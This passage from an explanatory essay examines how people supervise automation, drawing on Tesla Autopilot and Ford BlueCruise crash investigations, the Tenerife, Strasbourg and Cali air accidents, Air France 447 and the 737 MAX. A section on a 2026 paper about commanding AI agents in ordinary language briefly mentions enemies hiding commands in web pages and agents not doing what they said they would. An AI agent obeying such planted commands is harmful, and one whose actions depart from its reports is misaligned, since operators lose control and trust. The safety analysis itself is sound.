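Tesla's Autopilot is the best-known system of this kind. It combines cruise control that keeps a distance from the car ahead with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. NHTSA opened an investigation in August 2021 after Teslas using Autopilot hit emergency vehicles at the roadside. In 2022, NHTSA widened the investigation to examine whether Autopilot undermined the driver's supervision.

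NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes from January 2018 to August 2023 in which someone initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. Investigators excluded 165 because another vehicle was at fault, and 212 because the evidence was inconclusive or because Autopilot was not fully engaged or not relevant. In 211 of the remaining crashes, which killed 14 people, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or obstacle in its path.

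For 109 of these frontal crashes, investigators could estimate how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard:

| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

At 65 mph, a car covers nearly 480 feet in five seconds. But in the 135 crashes with enough data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers braked only in the last second or not at all, and 78% steered that late or not at all. In March 2023, a Tesla travelling at highway speed in North Carolina seriously injured a child getting off a school bus. NHTSA judged that an attentive driver would have seen both the child and the bus.

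Another 111 crashes began when a driver apparently switched off Autosteer without meaning to. A firm enough tug on the wheel turned off Autosteer but left the cruise control on, so the car kept its speed and drifted out of its lane. Of the 55 of these crashes that NHTSA studied in detail, 43 happened less than five seconds after the tug. These are close to mode errors, because the drivers seem to have thought the car was still steering.

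NHTSA thought Autopilot's design made both kinds of crash more likely. Autopilot resisted manual steering and then switched Autosteer off, whereas the other makers' systems NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed by themselves. NHTSA also thought the name "Autopilot" suggested a car that didn't need a driver. It called Tesla "an industry outlier" for combining weak checks on drivers with few limits on what Autopilot would do. The drivers in these crashes had met Tesla's requirements for showing that they were paying attention.

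The investigation can't show whether driving with Autopilot is more dangerous than driving without it, because it covered only crashes, not hazards that drivers noticed in time. There is also no reliable crash rate, because Tesla mostly learns of crashes in which airbags or similar devices fire, and airbags deploy in only about 18% of crashes reported to police. Tesla's totals can't be fairly compared with those of other makers, because its cars send far more crash data automatically. By the end of 2025, Tesla had submitted 2,439 reports, about 85% of the total, under a federal order on crashes with partial automation, according to the NTSB.

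### The recall and the Benavides verdict

In December 2023, Tesla recalled every model with Autopilot, about two million vehicles, and conceded that the system's controls might be insufficient for a driver who has to supervise constantly. The remedy was a software update that, according to Teslarati, added checks on drivers who used Autosteer away from controlled-access highways or when approaching traffic controls. The update could also suspend drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

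NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024, writing that a gap between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do "led to foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes", including at least 13 fatal ones. At the same time, the agency opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Part of the remedy was optional, and drivers could easily reverse it. The opening notice lists 20 crashes. Among two million cars, that could be a large improvement or none at all, depending on how many miles those cars had driven on Autopilot.

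In August 2025, a jury divided the responsibility for one such death. George McGee was driving a Tesla with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida, in 2019 when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through a junction where the road ended and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and badly injured her boyfriend.

Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame because he was speeding, had overridden the cruise control by pressing the accelerator, and had taken his eyes off the road. The federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

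The percentages reflect the jurors' judgement of responsibility, not how much each party physically contributed to the crash. The jury accepted that McGee was mainly at fault but still held Tesla partly responsible.

### Steering-wheel sensors, cameras and road limits

Carmakers have three main ways to stop drivers from relying too much on partial automation. The oldest is a sensor that measures torque, the slight turning force of a hand on the steering wheel. If the car detects none for a while, it warns the driver. The sensor doesn't detect where the driver is looking, and a weight hung on the wheel may register as a hand. In 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a truck in Williston, Florida, and its driver was killed. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of that trip and detected a hand on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. A more recent study of everyday driving, which the NTSB cites,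 found that drivers got a first hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average.

A camera can track the driver's eyes and head directly, but someone has to decide how long a driver may look away. Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme, wants a warning after three seconds of looking away from the road. It also wants one when shorter glances add up to 10 seconds out of the last 30. That count resets only when the driver looks at the road for two seconds. The European Union has required distraction warnings in all new cars since July 2026. The United States has no comparable standard, though the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) tests whether these systems detect a driver holding a phone-sized object and whether a weight on the steering wheel can defeat them.

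The third method is to block the system on roads it can't handle. Software can compare the car's position with a map, as Uber's did, and keep the system off outside approved roads. After the Williston crash, the NTSB asked six carmakers to add such limits. Tesla's recall relied on extra checks instead. A firm limit would have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on the road where McGee crashed, because that road ended at a junction.

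A different approach is to leave the driver some of the steering. The NTSB cites research showing that with shared steering, cars hold their lane less precisely but drivers stay more engaged. Bainbridge similarly advised letting operators keep some manual control. Hands-free systems lose this benefit because they are designed so that the driver doesn't have to steer.

### Two crashes with Ford's BlueCruise

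Ford's BlueCruise has both a camera and limits on where drivers can use it hands-free. In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-E cars in hands-free mode hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph, one in San Antonio and one in Philadelphia. Three people died. Neither the cars nor their drivers braked or steered before impact.

Ford's camera system warned the driver after five seconds of looking away, but a 0.2-second glance at the road restarted the count. The San Antonio driver was following directions to a charging station on the central screen. In the last five seconds he looked at the screen for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, with three brief glances at the road that totalled one second, and the system recorded him as attentive. The NTSB calculated that he had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, well over Euro NCAP's limit of 10. Ford's system had warned him twice in those 30 seconds,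 so earlier warnings might not have been enough.

The Philadelphia driver had been drinking, was driving about 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone and was probably using her phone. The car's driver-monitoring camera, on top of the steering column, recorded her as looking at the windshield. NTSB investigators tested this by having a man in the same model of car hold a phone at the top of the steering wheel and look at it, and the system consistently classified him as watching the road.

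The cars also had weaknesses that a driver might not guess. Above 65 mph, Ford's cruise control did not slow down for vehicles it had never detected moving, because Ford wanted to avoid false alarms from signs and bridges. The owner's manual did not mention this. Ford told investigators it would not expect automatic emergency braking to recognise a stationary car at highway speed at night. Uber had made a similar trade-off in Tempe, where its engineers reduced false alarms and relied on a person to catch real hazards.

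The limits on where drivers could use BlueCruise hands-free worked as intended, but both crashes happened on approved highways, and in Philadelphia the approval still applied in the work zone. In March 2026 the NTSB included driver distraction and overreliance on the automation in the probable cause of both crashes, along with alcohol in Philadelphia. It listed the failure to detect the stationary car as a contributing factor in San Antonio, and Ford's poor control of speed as a contributing factor in Philadelphia. It asked Ford to make BlueCruise count repeated short glances, distinguish looking at a phone from looking at the road, and keep emergency braking on whenever the system is in use. Carrier Management (2026) reports that NHTSA has also been investigating BlueCruise since 2025.

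### Inattention that designers could foresee

Carmakers can point out that they tell drivers to watch the road. When NHTSA widened the Autopilot inquiry, it also said that every car on sale needed a driver in control and that "all state laws hold the human driver responsible" (Fortune, 2022). Some of the drivers' behaviour is hard to excuse. The Philadelphia driver's drinking and speeding would have been dangerous in any car. In both Ford crashes, the driver just ahead had swerved around the stationary vehicles. The NTSB did not find that the Ford drivers misunderstood their cars, so better instructions would probably not have helped.

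The case against the makers depends on whether they could have predicted that drivers would stop watching. Bainbridge had described the problem in 1983, and Uber installed cameras that could have revealed it. In an IIHS survey cited by the NTSB, the share of owners comfortable treating their car as self-driving ranged from 12% for one maker's system to 52% for another's. Different makers may attract different buyers, but a gap that large suggests that design and marketing matter too. A company that can predict that some customers will stop watching can reduce the harm, for example by shortening the time before a warning.

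These arguments are compatible, since a driver can be at fault for doing something that the company should have expected. The Miami jury reached that conclusion, and the NTSB's lists of causes and contributing factors come close to it. The maker's argument justifies holding drivers responsible, but it is a poor basis for a safety plan because it assumes that drivers will keep watching after hours in which nothing happens.

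In Tempe, the software failed first, and Vasquez failed to catch its mistake. The same software would still have hit Herzberg at about the same speed if the driver's seat had been empty. These crashes don't support the view that the driver was the main danger and that automation was the solution. Waymo got its results by removing the driver from a car that could drive safely without one, which Uber's test car could not.

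## Ambiguous commands in aviation: Tenerife, Strasbourg and Cali

The Tempe crash began with a software failure, but an accident can also start when a person or machine interprets a command differently from the person who gave it. Aviation investigators have studied such misunderstandings for decades, including in three crashes that killed 829 people in total. The command went to another person in the first crash, to an autopilot in the second and to a navigation computer in the third.

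### Tenerife: "We are now at take-off"

On 27 March 1977, a bomb exploded in the terminal at Las Palmas, on Gran Canaria, and airliners diverted to Los Rodeos airport on Tenerife. They filled the parking area and blocked the taxiway, so when Las Palmas reopened, two Boeing 747s had to taxi along the runway. A KLM jet went to the far end and turned round to take off while a Pan American jet was still on the runway, with instructions to leave at the third exit. Low cloud had drifted across the airport, so the controllers could see neither aircraft.

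A crew needs two permissions to depart: a route clearance, which covers where to fly once airborne, and a take-off clearance. The KLM copilot told the tower that the aircraft was ready for take-off and waiting for its route. The transcript in the FAA's *Boeing 747-206B and Boeing 747-121*, an account by the US Federal Aviation Administration, contains the phrases that followed:

| Time | Words on the radio | What the speaker meant | What the listener understood |
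|---|---|---|---|
| 17:05:53 | Controller: "you are cleared to the Papa beacon", then "right turn after takeoff" | This is your route | KLM captain: we may take off |
| 17:06:09 | KLM copilot: "we're now at takeoff" | Probably: we are taking off | Controller: they are in position and waiting |
| 17:06:18 | Controller: "Okay" | Probably: I know you are waiting | Could pass for approval |
| 17:06:20 | Controller: "Stand by for takeoff ... I will call you" | Wait | Hard to hear in the KLM cockpit |
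| About the same time | Pan Am: "we are still taxiing down the runway" | Don't take off | Hard to hear in the KLM cockpit |

The KLM captain released the brakes while his copilot was still repeating the route. The copilot added that they were "at takeoff", but did not point out that they had no take-off clearance. When Spanish, American and Dutch investigators first listened to the tower recording together, hardly any of them realised that the phrase meant the aircraft was moving.

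The Pan Am crew had heard the exchange and radioed to make their position clear, but they transmitted at the same moment as the controller. The overlap caused a shrill noise in the KLM cockpit that lasted almost four seconds. Either message alone should have stopped the take-off. The Spanish investigators thought the controller's words were still intelligible through the noise, though less clear than they should have been.

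The KLM crew had one more chance to avoid the collision, because they could hear the controller ask Pan Am to report when it had left the runway, and Pan Am agree to do so. The KLM flight engineer asked his captain, "Is he not clear, that Pan American?" The captain replied, "Oh, yes." The aircraft collided about 13 seconds later, and 583 people died.

The instruction to leave at the third exit was also ambiguous because it didn't name the exit. The Pan Am crew weren't sure they had heard "third", so they asked, and the controller counted "one, two, three" for them. They still passed exit C-3, possibly because the next exit had an easier turn and they thought the controller had started counting from a later exit.

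In *Secretary of Aviation Report On Tenerife Crash* (1978), Spain's Secretary of Civil Aviation attributed the fundamental cause entirely to the KLM captain. He took off without clearance, did not obey the order to stand by, did not stop when Pan Am reported that it was on the runway, and gave his flight engineer a wrong answer. The report lists "inadequate language" and the overlapping transmissions only as contributing factors, along with the weather and a new Dutch law on working hours. Captains could be prosecuted for exceeding the legal limit, and this crew was close to reaching it.

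That division seems fair as far as the captain's duty goes, since he had known a moment earlier that he had no clearance of any kind. But it is little help in preventing a repeat, because another tired captain in a hurry could make the same mistake if a message about the route contains the words "cleared" and "takeoff".

### Standard phrases and readback

The Spanish investigators recommended exact compliance with clearances, standard and unequivocal language, and a clear gap in time between the route clearance and the take-off clearance. They also recommended keeping the word "take-off" out of route clearances. Controllers now say "departure" when they give a route and use "take-off" only for the permission itself, so a crew that has not heard "take-off" does not have permission, even if the crew expects it.

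The other main protection is readback, in which the pilot repeats an instruction and the controller listens for mistakes. It is good at catching a misheard number, but it can't catch a difference in meaning when both sides agree on the words. When the KLM copilot read back the route, the controller heard nothing to correct.

The accidents that standard phrases prevent go unrecorded, but some evidence suggests that ambiguous wording is still a problem. About 25 years after Tenerife, the Netherlands National Aerospace Laboratory studied incidents in which an aircraft or vehicle was wrongly on a runway. The main causes it identified included controllers' use of non-standard phrases, misuse of conditional clearances, and blocked transmissions, according to *Tenerife crash*, a thread on a pilots' forum. Better wording can't prevent blocked transmissions, which happen when two people transmit at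 once on a shared frequency.

### Strasbourg: −3.3 and −33

On the night of 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 operated by the French airline Air Inter flew into a mountain on its approach to Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The captain had 8,806 flying hours, but only 162 on the A320, according to the *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) by France's Ministry of Transport and Tourism.

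The crew had planned to approach from the other direction but had to change plans late. The captain noted that the new approach required a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. On the A320, a pilot could give the autopilot either an angle or a vertical speed. As the FAA's *Airbus A320-111* explains, both settings used the same knob and small window, and a push-button switched between them. In angle mode, the window showed "-3.3" for 3.3 degrees down. In vertical speed mode, it showed hundreds of feet per minute, so "-33" meant a descent of 3,300 feet per minute.

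The difference between the two can be worked out with a little trigonometry:

descent rate = ground speed × tan(descent angle)

The aircraft started down 11 nautical miles from the Strasbourg radio beacon and hit the mountain about 9 miles from it, roughly 45 seconds later. That is about 160 knots, or 16,200 feet per minute over the ground. The tangent of 3.3 degrees is 0.0577. The two settings therefore compare as follows:

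| Window | Mode | Descent rate | Height lost in 45 seconds | Altitude, starting from 5,000 feet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3.3 | Angle | About 930 feet per minute | 700 feet | 4,300 feet |
| −33 | Vertical speed | 3,300 feet per minute | 2,475 feet | 2,525 feet |

*The Air Inter A320 Accident near Strasbourg*, by the RVS research group at Bielefeld University, gives the altitude of impact with the mountain as 2,620 feet and the normal altitude at that point as 4,300 feet. The aircraft was descending about three and a half times too fast, at an angle of more than 11 degrees.

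The French commission could not prove that the captain was using the wrong mode. It considered a misunderstanding over the mode or an error in setting the value "quite probable", and a control panel fault very improbable. The cockpit showed the active mode near the number and on the main flight display. But the two pilots, who had never flown together, communicated poorly, left out required callouts and concentrated on lining up with the runway. Thirty seconds into the descent, the captain said they needed to watch it.

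If the commission was right, this was a mode error, in which the autopilot did exactly what its settings required. The commission also thought the design of the controls could have contributed, according to an extract published by Aviation Safety Network. A court later acquitted Bernard Ziegler, a former Airbus chief engineer, of charges over the design, Flight International reports.

Airbus changed the display to show vertical speed in full, so that a descent of 3,300 feet per minute now appears as "-3300". A pilot who expects "-3.3" is much more likely to notice four digits than a missing decimal point. Like the rubber wheel that Chapanis put on the B-17's landing gear control, the change makes two easily confused things different at a glance, so the pilot doesn't have to remember to check a separate label. Accident rates can't confirm the change's effect, because the mistake had probably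 caused only one crash, at Strasbourg, but Chapanis's results are a good reason to expect it to work. A pilot can still choose the wrong mode and not look at the window.

### Cali: the letter R

On 20 December 1995, an American Airlines Boeing 757 from Miami was descending at night towards Cali, Colombia, in a valley between mountains up to 14,000 feet high. The airport had no radar, so the controller knew the aircraft's position only from the pilots' reports. The *Cali Accident Report* (1996) by Aeronautica Civil, Colombia's aviation authority, describes two misunderstandings, one with the controller and one with the flight management computer, which stored the route and steered the aircraft along it.

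The controller cleared the flight "to Cali" and asked the crew to report passing Tulua, a radio beacon on the way. The captain replied that he was "cleared direct to Cali" and would report Tulua, and asked if that was correct. The controller said it was. He meant the normal route through Tulua, while the captain meant a straight line. Both men followed the readback procedure, but it didn't catch the misunderstanding because the word "direct" didn't sound wrong to the controller. When the captain entered the direct course, the computer deleted every point in between, including Tulua, from the display.

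The controller then offered a more direct approach to a different runway, and the crew accepted, which left them very little time to prepare. The new arrival route, Rozo 1, began at Tulua and ended near Rozo, a beacon 2.6 miles from the runway. The captain asked if he could fly direct to Rozo "and then do the Rozo arrival", which would have meant flying almost to the runway and back. The controller answered "affirmative". He later told investigators that he had not understood the purpose of the question and that his English was not good enough to find out.

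By then the aircraft had passed Tulua. One of the pilots looked at the approach chart, which marked Rozo with the letter R, and typed "R" into the computer. The computer listed 12 beacons, nearest first, but Rozo was not among them. The pilot chose the top entry, Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá about 130 miles away.

Colombia had assigned both beacons the letter R and the same radio frequency, but the navigation database could not hold two beacons with the same identifier in one country. Jeppesen Sanderson, which supplied the data, entered larger airports first, so Bogotá's Romeo got the R. When the company tried to enter Rozo, the software rejected the duplicate, and the rules then required the full name. A pilot could therefore select Rozo only by typing "ROZO", although the paper chart, also supplied by Jeppesen, still identified it as R.

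The autopilot turned left towards Bogotá while the aircraft kept descending. After about a minute and a half, the crew realised they were off course and turned back towards Cali, but a mountain was now in the way. The ground proximity warning sounded about 12 seconds before impact. The pilots added full power and raised the nose, but they forgot to retract the speedbrakes, wing panels they had extended to descend faster. Of the 163 people on board, 159 died.

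All four probable causes in the Colombian report, including poor planning and the failure to abandon the approach, concern the crew. The report lists the computer's deletion of intermediate points and the mismatch between chart and database as contributing factors. The airline required its pilots to verify the coordinates of a new point and get the other pilot's agreement before sending the aircraft there. The computer also displayed a preview of the new course. In simulator tests, entering "R" drew a dashed white line that ran off the edge of the map to the east-northeast, and the aircraft turned only after the pilot pressed another key. If the pilots had glanced at that line, they would probably have avoided the crash.

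Still, nobody had told the pilots that R meant different things on the chart and in the computer. This latent condition also existed elsewhere. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1996) counts 28 beacons outside the United States identified only by the letter R. Three other pairs of beacons were close enough together for their coordinates to look alike at first.

Both agencies asked the FAA to make computer displays match the charts, to keep intermediate points on the display after a "direct to" command, and to warn pilots about shared identifiers. Boeing had already written software that kept the intermediate points, but this aircraft did not have it. The NTSB also wanted arrival routes named after the point where they begin, under which this one would have been called Tulua 1.

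Before the Cali crash, American Airlines had taught more than 95% of its pilots about a similar crash near Kathmandu in 1992, in which a Thai Airways crew kept working with the flight computer as they flew into a mountain. The Cali pilots had probably attended that training. Aeronautica Civil concluded that telling crews about the hazard and advising them to switch the automation off was not enough.

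### Terrain warnings

A terrain warning protects an aircraft whether the danger comes from a wrong mode, a wrong beacon or something else, but it doesn't make the command clearer. The Air Inter A320 had no such system, although about 95% of comparable aircraft worldwide had one by 1992. French tests in the 1970s had produced many false alarms, so France did not require the system and the airline chose not to install it. Uber and Ford later made similar choices about false alarms, with similar results.

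The evidence for these warnings is much stronger than the evidence for standard phrases. In the five years before the United States required them in 1975, its airlines averaged 2.8 crashes a year in which a crew flew a working aircraft into the ground. From 1979 to 1989 they had three in total, according to the FAA's account of Strasbourg. Changes in air traffic procedures at the same time may explain some of that improvement. But crews also described to a confidential American reporting system at least 35 cases between 1983 and 1991 in which they believed a warning had prevented an accident.

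At Cali, the warning system worked but alerted the crew late, because older systems could not detect terrain ahead of the aircraft. The enhanced system compares the aircraft's position with a stored terrain map, so it can warn earlier and show the mountains on a screen. The NTSB asked the FAA to test it and require it if it proved effective. According to Aero Corner's *American Airlines Flight 965*, the crash led to such systems being installed on every jetliner.

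### The case against commanding AI in ordinary language

In *AI and the Limits of Natural Language for Command* (2026), a paper for the Australian Army Research Centre, Jamie Freestone draws on this kind of history to argue that armed forces should not use ordinary language to command AI in high-stakes tasks. Freestone starts from how language evolved. People used it with rivals as well as allies, and mostly in settings where the listener already knew the background, so words often have several meanings and speakers leave out what they expect the listener to fill in. In a programming language, by contrast, each symbol has one meaning and the programmer has to spell everything out.

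Armies have tried for centuries to make language more exact, with phonetic alphabets, readback and fixed formats for orders, but misunderstandings persist. Freestone cites the Charge of the Light Brigade and the Battle of Gettysburg, where vague orders led to disaster. Orders also leave out much of what a commander wants, such as avoiding casualties.

An AI agent has to turn such an instruction into exact actions, such as code or clicks, which may not match what the person intended. Freestone's everyday example is a request to book a flight "next Wednesday, some time around 7", which doesn't specify the week or whether 7 is in the morning. An army can't court-martial an agent for misunderstanding an order. Agents also receive instructions and data in the same form, so an enemy can deceive them by hiding a command in a web page.

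Freestone expects AI models to improve but thinks language will remain ambiguous. The paper therefore recommends limiting language-driven systems to low-stakes work such as summaries and translation. It also recommends barring agents from issuing orders or communicating with each other, and requiring a person to approve any action outside the system. Some of its remarks about how poorly agents perform are out of date, but the argument about language doesn't depend on them.

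People often resolve ambiguity by asking. Older software couldn't ask, which is one reason programmers had to be so explicit, but a language model can. An agent that asks "this Wednesday or next?" removes the ambiguity without anyone learning a programming language. Freestone accepts much of this. As a minimum safeguard, the paper recommends clarifying questions and "back briefing", in which the system restates in its own words what it is about to do. But it objects that these measures take time, narrow what the system will accept, and don't guarantee that the agent will do what it said.

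Strasbourg and Cali also weaken Freestone's contrast between ordinary and formal language. "-33" and "R" were formal commands, each with exactly one meaning to the machine, but the pilots didn't know what that meaning was. A formal language fixes how the machine interprets a command, but it can't ensure that the person giving the command knows that interpretation. The reliance on context that Freestone treats as a weakness would have helped at Cali, since a human navigator would hardly have taken R to mean a beacon near Bogotá.

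But the same accidents show that asking is less reliable than the reply implies, because a question helps only if someone has a doubt and the person who answers is better informed. The KLM flight engineer asked the right question and got a confident wrong answer. The Pan Am crew asked about the exit and still missed it. At Cali, the captain asked the controller several questions, and the answers left him more confused. At Strasbourg, nobody asked, because nobody had noticed a problem.

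Back briefing is more promising because it doesn't depend on anyone being in doubt. If the computer at Cali had stated that it was about to turn the aircraft towards Bogotá, the pilots would probably have stopped it. The dashed line showed the same turn, but they had to look for it. High stakes alone are therefore a poor reason to rule out ordinary language. It matters more whether the system has time to restate the command before doing something irreversible, and whether the person will pay attention. Freestone's case is strongest in combat, where there may be no time to give or consider a restatement. For slower work, much depends on how often AI agents ask for clarification when they should, which researchers have begun to measure in controlled tests.

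## Pilots handed a failing aircraft: Air France 447 and the Boeing 737 MAX

Pilots sometimes have to take over an aircraft whose sensors are wrong. Air France flight 447 crashed in 2009 after its airspeed readings failed. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019 after a sensor on each misreported the angle at which the wings met the air. All 574 people on the three aircraft died. In each case the designers had relied on the crew to recognise the fault and deal with it.

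### Air France 447: from blocked probes to a stall

*Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the BEA, France's civil aviation investigator, reconstructs the flight from recorders recovered from the seabed nearly two years after the crash. The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet, and the captain had just left the cockpit to rest. Ice crystals then probably blocked the pitot probes, tubes that measure airspeed from the pressure of the oncoming air. When the computers detected that the measured speeds disagreed, the autopilot and automatic thrust switched off.

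The A330's controls would still hold it close to level flight if nobody pulled or pushed the sidestick, so the copilots only had to keep the wings level with small movements and maintain a normal nose angle and engine power. Every speed display was working again about a minute after it failed. But the copilot who was flying, the least experienced of the three pilots, pulled the nose up.

| Time since autopilot switched off | Aircraft | Crew |
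|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Rolls right; stall warning sounds briefly, twice | Pilot flying takes control and pulls the nose up |
| 11 seconds | Climbing | Other copilot says they have lost the speeds |
| About 30 seconds | Near 37,000 feet; left-hand speed display recovers | Pilot flying lowers the nose partway after his colleague tells him to descend |
| 46 seconds | Stall warning starts again and sounds for 54 seconds | Pilot flying applies full thrust and pulls the nose up |
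| 92 seconds | Falling | Other copilot takes control; pilot flying takes it back without a word |
| 97 seconds | Near 35,000 feet, falling at 10,000 feet per minute | Captain returns |
| 263 seconds | Hits the sea | |

A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle, called the angle of attack. The airflow breaks away from the upper surface, lift drops, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. At cruising height the normal angle is already close to the stall, and climbing makes matters worse because an aircraft pays for height with speed:

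new speed² = old speed² − 2 × gravity × height gained

An aircraft flying at about 240 metres per second slows to about 200 when it climbs 3,000 feet (914 metres), even if its engines exactly balance the drag. Flight 447's engines were set too low to balance the drag, and its steeper angle added more. The displayed speed fell from about 275 knots to 185. The engines and controls worked normally throughout the descent.

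### What the crew saw and had never practised

The computers had detected the inconsistent airspeeds but did not display a message about them to the crew. The screen that lists failures showed consequences in quick succession, such as the loss of automatic thrust, and the second copilot read them out in a disorganised way. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds.

The flight director, a pair of green bars that show a pilot where to point the nose, disappeared and returned several times. When the long stall warning began, the bars were directing the pilot to climb at 1,400 feet per minute. They had returned in a different mode, and the crew never mentioned the change, much as the crew at Strasbourg apparently overlooked theirs. The BEA thinks the pilot flying may have trusted the bars over the warning.

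He may also have thought the aircraft was going too fast, since he said he had that impression and later tried to extend the speedbrakes. An aircraft shakes as it approaches a stall. The copilots' training material had also linked this shaking to excessive speed, although on the A330 it occurs only near a stall. The A330's computers normally prevent it from stalling, but the aircraft lost that protection when the airspeed readings failed.

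The stall warning became misleading. The software discarded angle-of-attack readings whenever the measured speed was below 60 knots, and flight 447 stalled so deeply that this happened repeatedly, silencing the warning. When the pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning returned. At least twice he reacted by pulling back, which silenced it again. By then it was probably too late to save the aircraft, so the misleading warning explains the captain's confusion better than it explains the crash.

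All three pilots had practised an airspeed failure in a simulator within the previous six months, but that exercise included no failure messages. Neither copilot had practised the procedure, or flying by hand, at high altitude. They had experienced stalls only in early training, at around 10,000 feet, when they knew a stall was coming and had prepared their response.

### From the pilots to the companies

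The BEA does not assign blame, but its summary of the Air France 447 accident lists the blocked probes and then five failures by the crew. Flying magazine reported that almost all the events in the chain related to crew training and expectations.

Flight 447's pilots were not the only ones to make these errors. The same report describes other crews that lost their airspeed readings in cruise, repeatedly failed to apply the procedure and doubted the stall warning. The BEA concluded that another crew could well ignore the first warnings too. Airbus, Air France and the regulators knew that probes iced up, but they considered the risk under control because a procedure existed and no flight had strayed far from its path. Air France had begun replacing the probes, and finished the first aircraft on 30 May 2009, a day before flight 447 took off.

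French courts have disagreed about whether Airbus and Air France were guilty of manslaughter. In 2023 a court acquitted both companies, finding errors of "imprudence" but no certain causal link to the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). In May 2026 an appeal court convicted them and fined each €225,000, the maximum. It held them "solely and entirely responsible", according to Daily Sabah's *Air France, Airbus found guilty of manslaughter in 2009 crash* (2026). Both companies said they would appeal, and analysts doubted that the ruling would change regulators' views, according to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026).

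"Solely" is hard to accept as a description of the physical causes, since the pilot's inputs stalled a working aircraft. It is easier to defend as a judgement about who could have prevented the crash in advance. If several trained crews mishandle the same failure, the next crew probably will too, and only the companies and regulators could have seen that pattern.

### How MCAS worked

The 737 MAX has larger engines than the older airliner it is based on. Boeing found in testing that the engines and their housings tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack was already high. It changed the aircraft's shape slightly and added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to push the nose back down.

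According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), which draws on the preliminary accident reports from Indonesia and Ethiopia, MCAS activated when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted and the measured angle of attack passed a threshold. It then moved the stabilizer, the horizontal surface at the tail, to lower the nose. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. If the measured angle was still too high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS moved the stabilizer again.

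With a correct reading, this cycle ends when the nose comes down. With a faulty sensor, the reading stays high and the cycle keeps repeating. The aircraft had two sensors, one on each side, but a high reading from either was enough to trigger MCAS. A check that the two agreed would have exposed the fault on all three flights known to have had it:

| Flight | Difference between sensors | What the crew did | Outcome |
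|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, the flight before the crash | About 20° | Countered several movements, cut off electric control of the stabilizer, restored it, cut it off again and adjusted it by hand | Landed |
| Lion Air 610, October 2018 | About 20° | Countered more than 20 movements in six minutes, but not the last few in full | 189 died |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302, March 2019 | About 59° | Cut off electric control with the nose still too heavy, then apparently restored it about half a minute before impact | 157 died |

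The first of these flights shows that pilots could save the aircraft, which is the best argument for blaming the crews who crashed. But its captain also switched the electric control back on, and when the trouble returned almost at once, he had the chance to try again.

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual that described what a false reading could do and instructed pilots to cut off electric control and leave it off for the rest of the flight. The instruction did not prevent the second crash four months later. The Ethiopian crew cut off electric control but still had to pull hard to hold the nose up, which may be why they turned it back on.

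### The pilots Boeing assumed

When Boeing assessed what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake, it assumed that pilots would readily recognise the problem, take "immediate" action to relieve the forces on the controls, and follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabilizer. These assumptions matched FAA guidance, and Boeing used them for all its models.

Boeing tested pilots in a simulator by moving the stabilizer the way MCAS would. The pilots felt the column get heavier, saw the trim wheel turn and noticed the nose drop. Boeing did not simulate the sensor fault that would trigger MCAS, so the pilots experienced none of the fault's other effects. On the real flights, the control column shook to warn of a stall from take-off, and the captain's and first officer's airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Each of those symptoms could point to a different checklist.

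The crews reacted quickly. The Ethiopian captain began to correct the first stabilizer movement about three seconds after it stopped. But Boeing had counted on pilots to diagnose the problem, not just correct the movement. The runaway stabilizer procedure was meant for a stabilizer that keeps moving, but MCAS moved it in bursts.

Because Boeing assumed pilots would cope, it rated a false activation as "major", two levels below "catastrophic", and this rating determined how strict the equipment requirements were. The loss of all airspeed readings on the A330 had the same rating for much the same reason, and the BEA concluded that the assumptions behind that rating did not hold on flight 447.

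Both makers had in effect assumed that the share of failures the supervisor misses, a term in the formula for supervised machines, was close to zero. Two of the three crews that faced an MCAS failure lost the aircraft. Three flights are far too few for a reliable rate, but enough to reject a figure near zero.

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted Boeing, and then other airliner manufacturers, to reassess every case in which they had assumed pilots would respond promptly and correctly, this time accounting for all the alerts the fault would set off. It also asked the FAA to develop tested methods for checking such assumptions and to require systems that show pilots which action to take first. In 2002, a joint FAA and industry study had already found that no method existed for estimating how likely pilots were to make errors with a given design.

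NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said, "We saw in these two accidents that the crews did not react" as Boeing and the FAA had assumed, according to AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019). AVweb's *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms* notes that he also stressed that the report did not analyse the pilots' actions. The NTSB therefore did not clear the crews, but it faulted a safety case that required them to respond correctly the first time.

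### Which flying skills fade

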